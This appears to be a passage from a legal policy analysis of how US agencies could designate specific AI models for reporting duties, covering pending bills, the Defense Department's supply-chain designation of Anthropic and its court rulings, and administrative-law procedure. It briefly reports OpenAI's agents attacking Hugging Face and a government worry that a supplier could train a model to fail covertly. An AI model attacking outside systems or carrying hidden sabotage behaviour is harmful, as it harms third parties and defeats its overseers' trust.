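The bill provides a hearing only to contest a penalty. A developer gets no individual hearing before Commerce designates its model, and has no right to show that the model shouldn't be covered even though it meets the threshold. Designations don't expire, and the Secretary has no duty to review them. A model designated in 2027 for being among the best at hacking would stay covered even after dozens of cheaper models had surpassed it.

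General administrative law would fill some of the gap. Commerce would normally have to publish the proposed regulation and take comments, and a developer could challenge the result in court. The developer could also petition the department to change the regulation, but the department would have no fixed deadline to answer.

The text supports two readings of what it means to "designate" a model by regulation. If the regulation only describes a class, such as every model above a certain cyber score, developers must work out their own status, and there would be little to decide at an individual hearing. If the regulation lists models by name, each developer faces an individual decision in the form of a general rule, and Commerce would have to amend the rule for each new model. The definition of a covered model as one "designated by the Secretary" fits the second reading slightly better, but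 a list would be out of date almost as soon as Commerce finished it.

The bill's rule on modified models is the closest it comes to a decision about a single company. Someone who substantially modifies a covered model becomes a covered developer if the Secretary determines that the change causes the model to meet a threshold. No procedure governs that determination. The rule is also poorly targeted, since a covered model will normally have met a threshold already. It doesn't cover the more worrying case, in which someone fine-tunes an uncovered model into a dangerous one. Commerce would have to designate that model separately.

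The bill's standard is based on risk, while the earlier equivalent-performance clause in California's SB 1047 was based on capability. A risk standard suits a general rule better than individual orders, because Commerce would have to explain only once how a given level of capability could cause serious harm, and could then compare each model with that level. The explanation would also be easier to write than a prediction of damage like the one Judge Collyer demanded in MetLife's case, because the bill requires only that models "could pose significant risks".

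### Other federal proposals

Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on July 23 with far heavier consequences and much narrower coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its AI system after an incident. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at American cloud rates and a company selling access to it took in at least $500 million from those sales the year before. DeepSeek-V3 cost far too little to train to be covered. The difference in coverage between Moran's two bills makes sense, since a mistake about coverage does a company much more harm when the result is a shutdown rather than a report.

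Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to an evaluation program at the Department of Energy. The department could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. That would be as hard as passing a law, since it needs both chambers and normally the President's signature, though Congress would start from a finished proposal. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, the department could propose a definition that covered more models.

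The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have given the agency even less authority. The Commerce Department could only have recommended changes in coverage to Congress, much as California's Department of Technology now does for its legislature. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Anthropic's draft legislation of October 2026 and a separate Senate draft have no formal standing unless a member of Congress introduces them.

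### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act had the most visible momentum but hadn't left committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill had three sponsors from each party and that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. In August one of the sponsors, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee vote in September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models. There is no sign that the vote took place.

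The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year. Moran's reporting bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not become law either. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

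Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On November 19 she released a new section-by-section summary and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished, so its wording on thresholds remained open. Under the summary, a federal minimum would replace the July bill's ban on new state obligations, and more protective state laws would survive. If that change reaches the final text, a state could designate a capable model below 10^26 even if no federal official could.

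## The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic

On March 3, 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each in a different court. A trial judge in California ruled for the company in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in September. The dispute was about contract terms, so neither court had to decide how capable Anthropic's models were. Even so, the rulings are the most direct evidence of how American judges review a contested designation of an AI company.

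### From contract talks to a designation

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

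On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

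The Defense Department made the formal designations under section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Defense Department, for national security systems | Any executive agency, for a wider range of information technology |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
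| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available | The same |
| Advance notice to the company | None | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Court | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

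An agency that skips the notice under section 4713 must provide it as soon as practicable afterwards. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth made the urgency finding.

### What Anthropic learned, and when

Anthropic knew in February that Hegseth might designate it, but not why the department thought the company might sabotage its own product. The only analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it on March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

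Hegseth signed the determination the next day. On March 4, Anthropic received a letter that gave his conclusions in the words of the statute, took effect immediately and allowed 30 days to appeal. Anthropic didn't see the supporting documents until after it sued on March 9. The department took about three months to finish its reconsideration. Anthropic reported receiving the decision on June 4, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company then filed a second petition, which the D.C. Circuit combined with the first.

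### The practical consequences

The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The Defense Department gave its own offices 180 days to stop using it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that it would lose at least half of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026, if the measures stayed in force. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but its evidence dated from after a court had suspended the measures.

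The designation's formal legal effect was much narrower than the ban in Hegseth's post. Government lawyers conceded that he had no statutory basis for banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records their statements that contractors could keep using Claude for other federal or commercial work. Customers still had to plan around the broader ban because Hegseth never withdrew it.

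### The case for speed and secrecy

The government's strongest argument is that nobody can fully inspect a modern AI model. A supplier could train a new version to fail in certain situations, and tests might not reveal it. A supplier that learns it is under suspicion could also act before the government removes its product. In wartime, a military that has stopped trusting a supplier cannot reasonably keep depending on it through weeks of hearings. The department said that an Anthropic executive had already questioned the use of Claude in one operation, and that Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time for exceptions to its restrictions.

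The separate justification for secrecy is that explaining how officials detect sabotage would help a saboteur avoid detection, and that some of the evidence may come from intelligence sources. Congress accepted this reasoning in both statutes, which let the department limit what it discloses. The government argued that Anthropic could protect itself after the designation by asking for reconsideration and by suing. It also argued that judges should defer to officials' predictions about security risks because such predictions are within the officials' expertise.

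Anthropic argued that it should have received notice because the department had misunderstood how its product worked. The company delivers a finished model and afterwards can't access it, change it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. The department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. Amodei had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. If Anthropic had seen the memo, it could have explained the technical facts in a short letter. The government stopped defending its claim about remote shutdown once the company explained them in court.

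The facts of this case also weaken the arguments for speed and secrecy. The department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and Michael emailed Anthropic on March 4 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government filed its entire record on the public docket. The worry about future models is more serious, but Lin pointed out that the department decides when to install a new model, so it had time to hear from the company.

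### Four rulings

| Date (2026) | Court and statute | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California trial court, section 3252 | Suspended the designation and the social media orders | Preliminary |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 | Refused to suspend the designation | Preliminary |
| August 27 | California trial court, section 3252 | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims | Final ruling by the trial judge |
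| September 25 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 | Upheld the designation | Decision on the merits; Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found only that the measures were likely unlawful. Hours later, Michael posted that the designation was "in full force and effect" because the injunction didn't cover section 4713, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The ruling therefore didn't restore Anthropic's defense business.

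The D.C. Circuit's April order was also preliminary. The judges expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They still refused to suspend the designation because they gave more weight to the danger of a court managing military purchases during an active conflict. That reasoning has little bearing on whether the department had followed the law.

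### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin's August ruling addressed each of Anthropic's claims. On the First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it *would* have done the same if Anthropic had stayed silent. It argued that Anthropic's refusal of its terms alone created the risk. Lin rejected this because the same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and officials raised a supply-chain concern only after the dispute became public.

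On due process, Lin asked whether the government had both damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away a legal right. She found that it had, because the company lost its right to compete for federal contracts. She relied on *Hesai*, an August D.C. Circuit decision on the Pentagon's "Chinese military company" label. Under that decision, unless there is a real emergency, the government must notify a company before applying the label, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply. Lin weighed the interests on both sides and found no emergency.

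She also held that Anthropic didn't fit section 3252. The law covers adversaries who secretly interfere with a system, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The department had also made procedural mistakes. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered one. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. She noted that Michael warned on March 17 that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later discussed only the risk from updates.

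The government won on some issues. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. She also left the department free to choose another supplier. But she set aside the entire designation, whereas in *Hesai* the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors and left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

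### Why the government won in Washington

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in September. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and he considered this manipulation of its design. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she was applying a different law. The majority also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims, so *Hesai* doesn't guarantee advance notice whenever the government designates a domestic company.

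Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

I find her reading more convincing, because every careful developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority's reading could make all those developers supply-chain risks. The majority did have a practical point that trained restrictions can get in the way of government work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Lin found that the two restrictions in dispute were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

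After the two courts' rulings, the section 4713 designation still bars Anthropic's products from Defense Department work but not from the rest of the government. The D.C. Circuit hadn't ruled on the rehearing request by mid-November.

### The June export-control suspension

While both lawsuits were pending, an export-control action led Anthropic to suspend two of its models from June 12, 2026 until the end of the month. For certain uses and destinations, the Commerce Department can quickly restrict a single company by informing it that it needs a license, without first making a general rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual public-comment requirements and from arbitrary-and-capricious review, although a company can still bring constitutional claims.

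The suspension lasted less than three weeks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives a company 30 days just to answer a notice, so under that timetable the suspension would have ended before Anthropic's reply was due. Court review afterwards does little for a company in that position. Its best protection is a right to be heard within days.

### What carries over to a reporting law

The courts disagreed largely because Congress used different words in two similar statutes. A reporting law that let an agency designate a model for equivalent capability "or other relevant risks" would invite the same kind of broad reading as "otherwise manipulate". If the law limited the agency to evidence of capability, a developer's contract terms and public statements would be irrelevant.

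A capability standard would also help an agency answer a claim of retaliation, because the agency could show that it would have designated any model with the same score. Hegseth had no comparable way to do this. The defense would be incomplete, since an agency could still choose to test its critics' models first. The official who negotiates with a developer also shouldn't write the case against it, as Michael did. CAISI could face the same conflict if it had to ask companies for voluntary access to their models while recommending which models to designate.

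The government's arguments for urgency and deference apply much less well to a reporting designation. In Washington, the judges were reluctant to tell a military at war which supplier to trust, and a reporting agency isn't choosing a supplier. A designated developer could keep selling its model while it contested the designation, so a few weeks' delay would usually mean only a late report. Some secrecy would still make sense, because publishing the questions in a weapons or hacking test would help people misuse them and let developers train for the test. But the agency could withhold the questions and still show the developer its scores and the agency's reasoning.

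Designation under a reporting law would also have less severe consequences than the Defense Department's designation, so the law could offer less procedure than Lin required for Anthropic, provided the agency described the designation accurately. If officials announced it as a finding that the company was dangerous, customers might leave, as Anthropic's did in March, even though the law only required the company to file reports.

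## What the cases show about granting the power

This section compares six powers to single out a firm, a farm or a model. Five are already law, and the sixth is in Rep. Moran's bill.

| Power | Automatic trigger | Evidence needed to designate | Who decides | Consequence | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models, judged on seven unweighted criteria | European Commission | Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, security | None on public record |
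| Dodd-Frank Act, section 113 | None for nonbanks | A finding that the company could threaten financial stability | Two-thirds of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, including the Treasury Secretary | Federal Reserve supervision, including capital rules | Four, all since ended |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Size tests in some markets | Reasonable cause to find a risk to consumers | The Director | Reports and examinations | Fewer than 20 by September 2025 |
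| Clean Water Act (farms) | Number of animals | Significant pollution, confirmed by an inspection | EPA or a state | Permit, manure plan, annual report | Rarely; no national count |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | None; Commerce would set thresholds | Capability that could pose significant risks | Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Incident reports within seven days | Never; not law |
| Supply-chain risk statutes | None | Risk of sabotage or manipulation, with no less intrusive remedy | Defense Secretary or another agency head | Exclusion from contracts | Against Anthropic, once under each statute |

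Regulators have used all of these powers sparingly, but for different reasons. The Commission has had few models to designate below such a low threshold, the Bureau spent years under directors who didn't want the power, and farm inspections take staff time. These cases aren't enough to show that designation powers will inevitably go unused.

The Bureau has designated more companies than the Council, but the Council may well have designated a larger share of its candidates. The Bureau had an estimated 154,430 companies to choose from and designated fewer than one in 7,700, while only nonbanks with at least $50 billion in assets passed the Council's first screen. The Bureau's power has the lightest consequences, but its higher count is therefore weak evidence that regulators designate more readily when less is at stake.

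GE Capital got its designation lifted by changing its business, and MetLife got its overturned in court. AIG, Prudential, World Acceptance and Google were released after a new administration took over, although AIG had also shrunk. Designations seem to last about as long as the officials who support them stay in office. This is based on a handful of companies, and the sample leans toward those that fought designation, because companies that consented to the Bureau's supervision stay anonymous.

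None of these cases shows whether designation reduced harm. No regulator has yet designated an AI model for its capabilities, so nobody knows whether courts would uphold a decision based on test scores.

### What the power would add

A designation order can cover one model without covering others trained with similar compute. To cover DeepSeek-V3 by compute, a legislature would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also cover every ordinary model trained with that much. Maldonado calls this kind of over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. She also points out that fixed definitions can put two equally capable models under different rules, which an agency could correct by designating the one below the threshold.

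Designation also makes it less worthwhile to train just under the line. Counting compute involves choices. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) lists several, including whether the repeated part counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, and whether a small model is covered if it is built on a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. A developer near the line can make the choices that keep it below. Regulators may then audit training practices, which costs both sides money without making anyone safer. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 gains less from these choices if the agency can designate its model anyway. It is hard to say how much this matters, since there is no well-known case of a developer holding back a run to avoid an American reporting law, and the present duties are light enough that few would bother.

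Designation is usually defended as fair because reporting costs little, but that argument works only if the statute gives designated developers a short, closed list of duties. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau put the cost of one of its examinations at $27,000 in staff time, which even a small AI company could bear. But frontier AI laws usually require more than reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that nearly all of them also require security measures such as protecting model weights, and that they commonly require risk assessment and mitigation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would add federal minimum standards, government examinations and quarterly disclosures on the automation of AI research. It limits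 these duties to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", so a startup designated into them would have good reason to object.

### Objections and replies

Any designation power would cost small developers some certainty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists as a key advantage of a compute threshold that training runs below it escape the regulatory burden, and a designation power weakens that assurance. *Legal Considerations* warns that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies overcomply out of caution and others undercomply and are punished. Two limits would remove most of the problem. The statute could make models below 10^24 FLOP ineligible for designation, and duties could begin only after an order, so that no developer would break the law by failing to predict its own designation. SB 1047's performance clause lacked the second protection.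 Developers might still have to file reports later, but they can plan for that. The drawback of the compute floor is that it would exclude a specialized tool like MegaSyn.

The tests are also imperfect. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a reasoning model reliably does better when it has more time to think, so it doesn't have a single score. An agency would have to specify how much computing a model could use per answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them. Z.ai and DeepSeek now advertise their benchmark results, and might publish fewer if a high score brought legal duties.

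An agency that runs its own private tests on open weights doesn't need the developer's results, and it can designate only models that clearly pass. Its errors would then mostly leave capable models uncovered, as they are under current law. The objection still has force for closed models, especially those the developer doesn't sell.

Of the objections to granting the power, recent events best support the one about political misuse. The Defense Department designated Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, and ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for legislation and doesn't list the blocked releases, but the June export-control action against Anthropic fits that description.

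Officials did these things without a power to designate AI models, so withholding that power wouldn't have protected Anthropic. A statute that based designation on measurements and imposed only a reporting duty would give officials less to abuse than procurement or export law does, but it would still add to their powers. To keep them from singling out their critics' models for testing, Congress could require the agency to test every eligible model that reaches a set rank on a public index.

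Staffing is a more practical worry. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical competence to remain scarce in government even if money isn't, and want regulators to concentrate their experts on the largest developers. ARI thinks the government can keep enough expertise but probably can't examine every covered developer continuously. The FRONTIER Act authorizes no money and creates its new Under Secretary in a single line of the definitions. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. CAISI lost two prominent people, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, in 2026.

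However, CAISI published tests of five Chinese models in the ten months to July 2026, including R1, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Designating one of them would have added a written decision to work it had already done. A contested case would take much more work, since MetLife alone submitted 21,000 pages. An agency with few lawyers might avoid designating companies likely to sue and so use the power mainly on small firms.

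The cases also show such powers going unused. An unused power may still influence companies that want to avoid designation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acknowledged this about its own power, though it expected the effect to be small. The main danger is that legislators will treat the power as a reason not to fix the compute threshold. Requiring the agency to answer outside petitions, as the stormwater program does, would at least make it explain its inaction.

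### Other ways to reach the same models

Legislators have alternatives. The table applies four of them, along with designation, to models that a 10^26 line misses or may miss.

| Model | Line fixed at 10^25 | Line lowered as training gets more efficient | Companies spending over $1 billion a year | Duty to notify on passing stated tests | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | No for V3, unlikely for R1 | Not at release; perhaps the same run in 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
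| GLM-5.2 | Compute unknown | Compute unknown | Probably not | Yes, with a hacking test | Yes |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | Compute unknown | Compute unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MegaSyn | No | No | No | Only with a chemistry test and no generality requirement | Only on the same conditions |
| Strong unsold model from a small company | Depends on compute | Depends on compute | No | Yes, if the company runs the tests | Only if the agency hears of it |

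Lowering the fixed threshold is the simplest option and the least selective. A threshold of 10^25 would still have missed V3, and any lower threshold would become outdated in the same way as the present one.

Supporters of updating the threshold disagree about which way it should move. ARI wants the regulator to adjust it on a fixed cycle so that coverage stays "focused on the frontier itself", and *Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects it to rise so that it affects only a few systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. A threshold set at 10^26 in 2024 would therefore have to reach 1.6 × 10^27 by 2026 to keep pace. To keep covering whatever was dangerous in 2024, the threshold would instead have to fall. On the estimates applied earlier to SB 1047's performance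 clause, it would drop to between 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 by 2026. The rising threshold would then be between 80 and almost 600 times as high as the falling one. A statute that only tells an agency to keep the threshold current would leave the agency to choose between them, and a rising threshold would miss more models like V3 every year.

Updating has also gone badly in the past. *Legal Considerations* says American export controls once defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the figure, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years. Kimi K3 had a successor in less time than a new federal rule can take. Rulemaking can last from several months to several years, and White House review of an important rule typically adds several months.

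Before Ball joined the White House science office, he and Ramakrishnan proposed a law that would apply to companies based on their spending, rather than to individual models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration, and argue that frontier companies change much more slowly than their models, so the trigger would need fewer revisions. Agencies already know how to deal with firms that split up to stay below a threshold, because banking and labor law have tests for common control.

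Covering companies captures many of the models that a compute threshold misses. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini are covered because OpenAI is, and so would be dozens of small models working together as one system. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly suggests that lawmakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of single models, because separate requirements for closely related models could be redundant. Company coverage also includes risks that don't come from any model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

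Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger fails where designation is most useful. MegaSyn's developers spent far less than that on general AI, and Z.ai, with 2025 revenue of $105 million, probably did too. DeepSeek's total spending isn't public, and the $5.6 million estimate for V3 covers only the main training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their trigger could be underinclusive if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. They would want heavy public investment in defending critical infrastructure, and they doubt that limits on who may possess such models would work without close international cooperation.

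One law could include both a spending threshold and agency designation. The threshold would cover the large companies without any test, and the agency would need to designate only capable models from companies below it. That would leave far fewer models to consider, which also weakens the staffing objection. ARI's blueprint instead requires both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in yearly training costs, so its spending requirement can only narrow coverage, as SB 1047's cost floor did.

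A duty to notify would make developers report when a model passes stated tests. It is the only option here that could reveal a strong model its maker isn't selling, and the agency wouldn't have to find every candidate itself. But it relies on developers to run the tests, and an open-ended duty would give them a reason not to. Requiring the tests for any model above 10^24 FLOP would remove that incentive, though it would burden companies whose models are far from passing. A foreign developer might ignore the duty, and the agency would then have to test the weights itself. The two powers work well together, since notices give the agency evidence and designation lets it cover developers who don't report.

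### What Congress would have to write

An American agency can designate models only if a statute lets it, and two recent decisions affect how Congress should word that statute. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, so an ambiguity no longer gives the agency power.

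*Legal Considerations* shows the difference with a dispute over the words "small electric motor". The Energy Department read them to include motors of up to 3 horsepower, manufacturers sued, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department because its reading was reasonable. Today the court would adopt the reading it thought best. A clause covering models "as capable as frontier models" would raise the same problem. A developer could argue that a model must match the best covered model, the agency could argue that matching the weakest is enough, and a judge would decide.

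Congress can avoid this by delegating openly. The Supreme Court recognized that some statutes expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and that others use words like "appropriate" or "reasonable" to give it flexibility. Under such statutes, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and explained its reasoning. They also still review an agency's factual findings deferentially. A designation law should therefore turn as many disputes as possible into questions of fact, such as whether a model scored above a published level, rather than questions about what "equivalent" means.

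The word "appropriate" is a risky shortcut, however, since Judge Collyer relied on it when she faulted the Council for ignoring MetLife's costs.

The Constitution bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to an agency. *Legal Considerations* notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for violating this rule only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined to adopt the stricter rule some lawyers had hoped for and upheld, 6–3, a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission charge phone companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority, and it must give more guidance when the power is greater. A power to require reports therefore needs less guidance than a power to license or suspend models. The blog Notice & Comment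 predicts that lower courts will develop this sliding scale.

The phone law describes the subsidized services as an "evolving" set that the agency updates as technology advances, and the challengers argued that this let the agency redefine them at will. The majority disagreed because every service still had to meet the statute's criteria, which it read as separately mandatory. An AI capability standard that moves with the frontier should survive for the same reason, provided its criteria bind the agency. A list like the EU's Annex XIII, whose seven factors officials must consider but may weigh as they like, would be easier to challenge, as would a final clause allowing designation for "other relevant factors". According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025), the dissent noted that the law's open-ended provisions on "additional"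 services can still be challenged.

A broad clause can also give the agency less power than its drafters expected. Under the major questions doctrine, courts reject an agency's claim to power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted it. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for coverage. The department uses compute for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of efficient model, and a skeptical court rules that Congress never clearly approved the change. An agency trying to cover a future model like DeepSeek's could lose the same way. The statute should expressly state that the agency may designate a model trained below the compute trigger, and on what evidence.

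The standard can be simple. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best models across a range of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, asks whether a general-purpose model outperforms everything that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either general benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum's test would work better in a statute because it can cover a model whose main strength is hacking. GLM-5.2 would probably have met it in June 2026, when it matched hacking models that were only four months old. The test also avoids having to choose the best or the weakest covered model as the point of comparison, and a designated model would stop qualifying once a better one had been widely deployed for a year.

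## What procedure a designated developer should get

Congress could create a designation power without specifying a procedure for it, much as Moran's bill does. A designated developer would then have only the procedural protections in the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Those protections are probably weaker than most companies expect.

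### If the statute is silent

Two old U.S. Supreme Court cases about property taxes in Denver distinguish decisions that require a hearing from those that don't. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), a local board charged landowners for paving a street, and each owner's share depended on his own lot. The owners could file written objections, but the Court held that they also needed a chance to support them "by argument and proof". In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing anyone, and the Court upheld the increase. Justice Holmes reasoned that officials can't hear everyone affected by a rule for many people, and that those people are protected by their power over the officials who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* because it involved only a few owners, who were "exceptionally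 affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

Lowering the compute trigger to 10^25 would be like the Denver-wide increase, so no developer could demand a hearing. A finding that GLM-5.2 hacks as well as a covered model would be like the paving charge, because it concerns one company and depends on facts about its product. Moran's bill could resemble either, depending on whether Commerce's regulation sets a general score or lists models by name. Even with a general score, an official's decision about whether a particular model reached it would concern one company.

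To claim constitutional due process, a designated developer would have to show that designation deprives it of liberty or property. Having to write reports may not count as a deprivation. Harm to a company's reputation usually isn't enough alone, which is why Judge Lin looked for a lost legal right in Anthropic's case. Trade secrets are probably the best argument, since the Supreme Court treats them as property and a public report could expose them. A foreign developer may have no claim at all, because the D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that a foreign organization without property or presence in the United States has no due process rights. A laboratory in Beijing that only posts weights online could fit that description.

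The APA adds little procedural protection. It requires a trial-like hearing only when another statute calls for a decision "on the record". Other orders are informal, and the Act guarantees little more for them than the right to bring a lawyer when required to appear, a decision within a reasonable time, and a brief explanation when the agency denies a written request. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), a federal agency had ordered a steelmaker to take back pension plans that were about $2 billion short. The company complained that the agency hadn't shown it the evidence, given it a proper chance to answer, told it the standards or explained the decision adequately. The Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't add those protections to the ones in the Act. If Congress wants designated developers to have them, it has to put them in a statute.

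### Weighing reports against suspensions

Where due process does apply, judges use the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure it requires. LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a summary for law students, lists three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including its costs. As rough arithmetic, a safeguard is worth adding if

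$$\Delta p \times L > C + D$$

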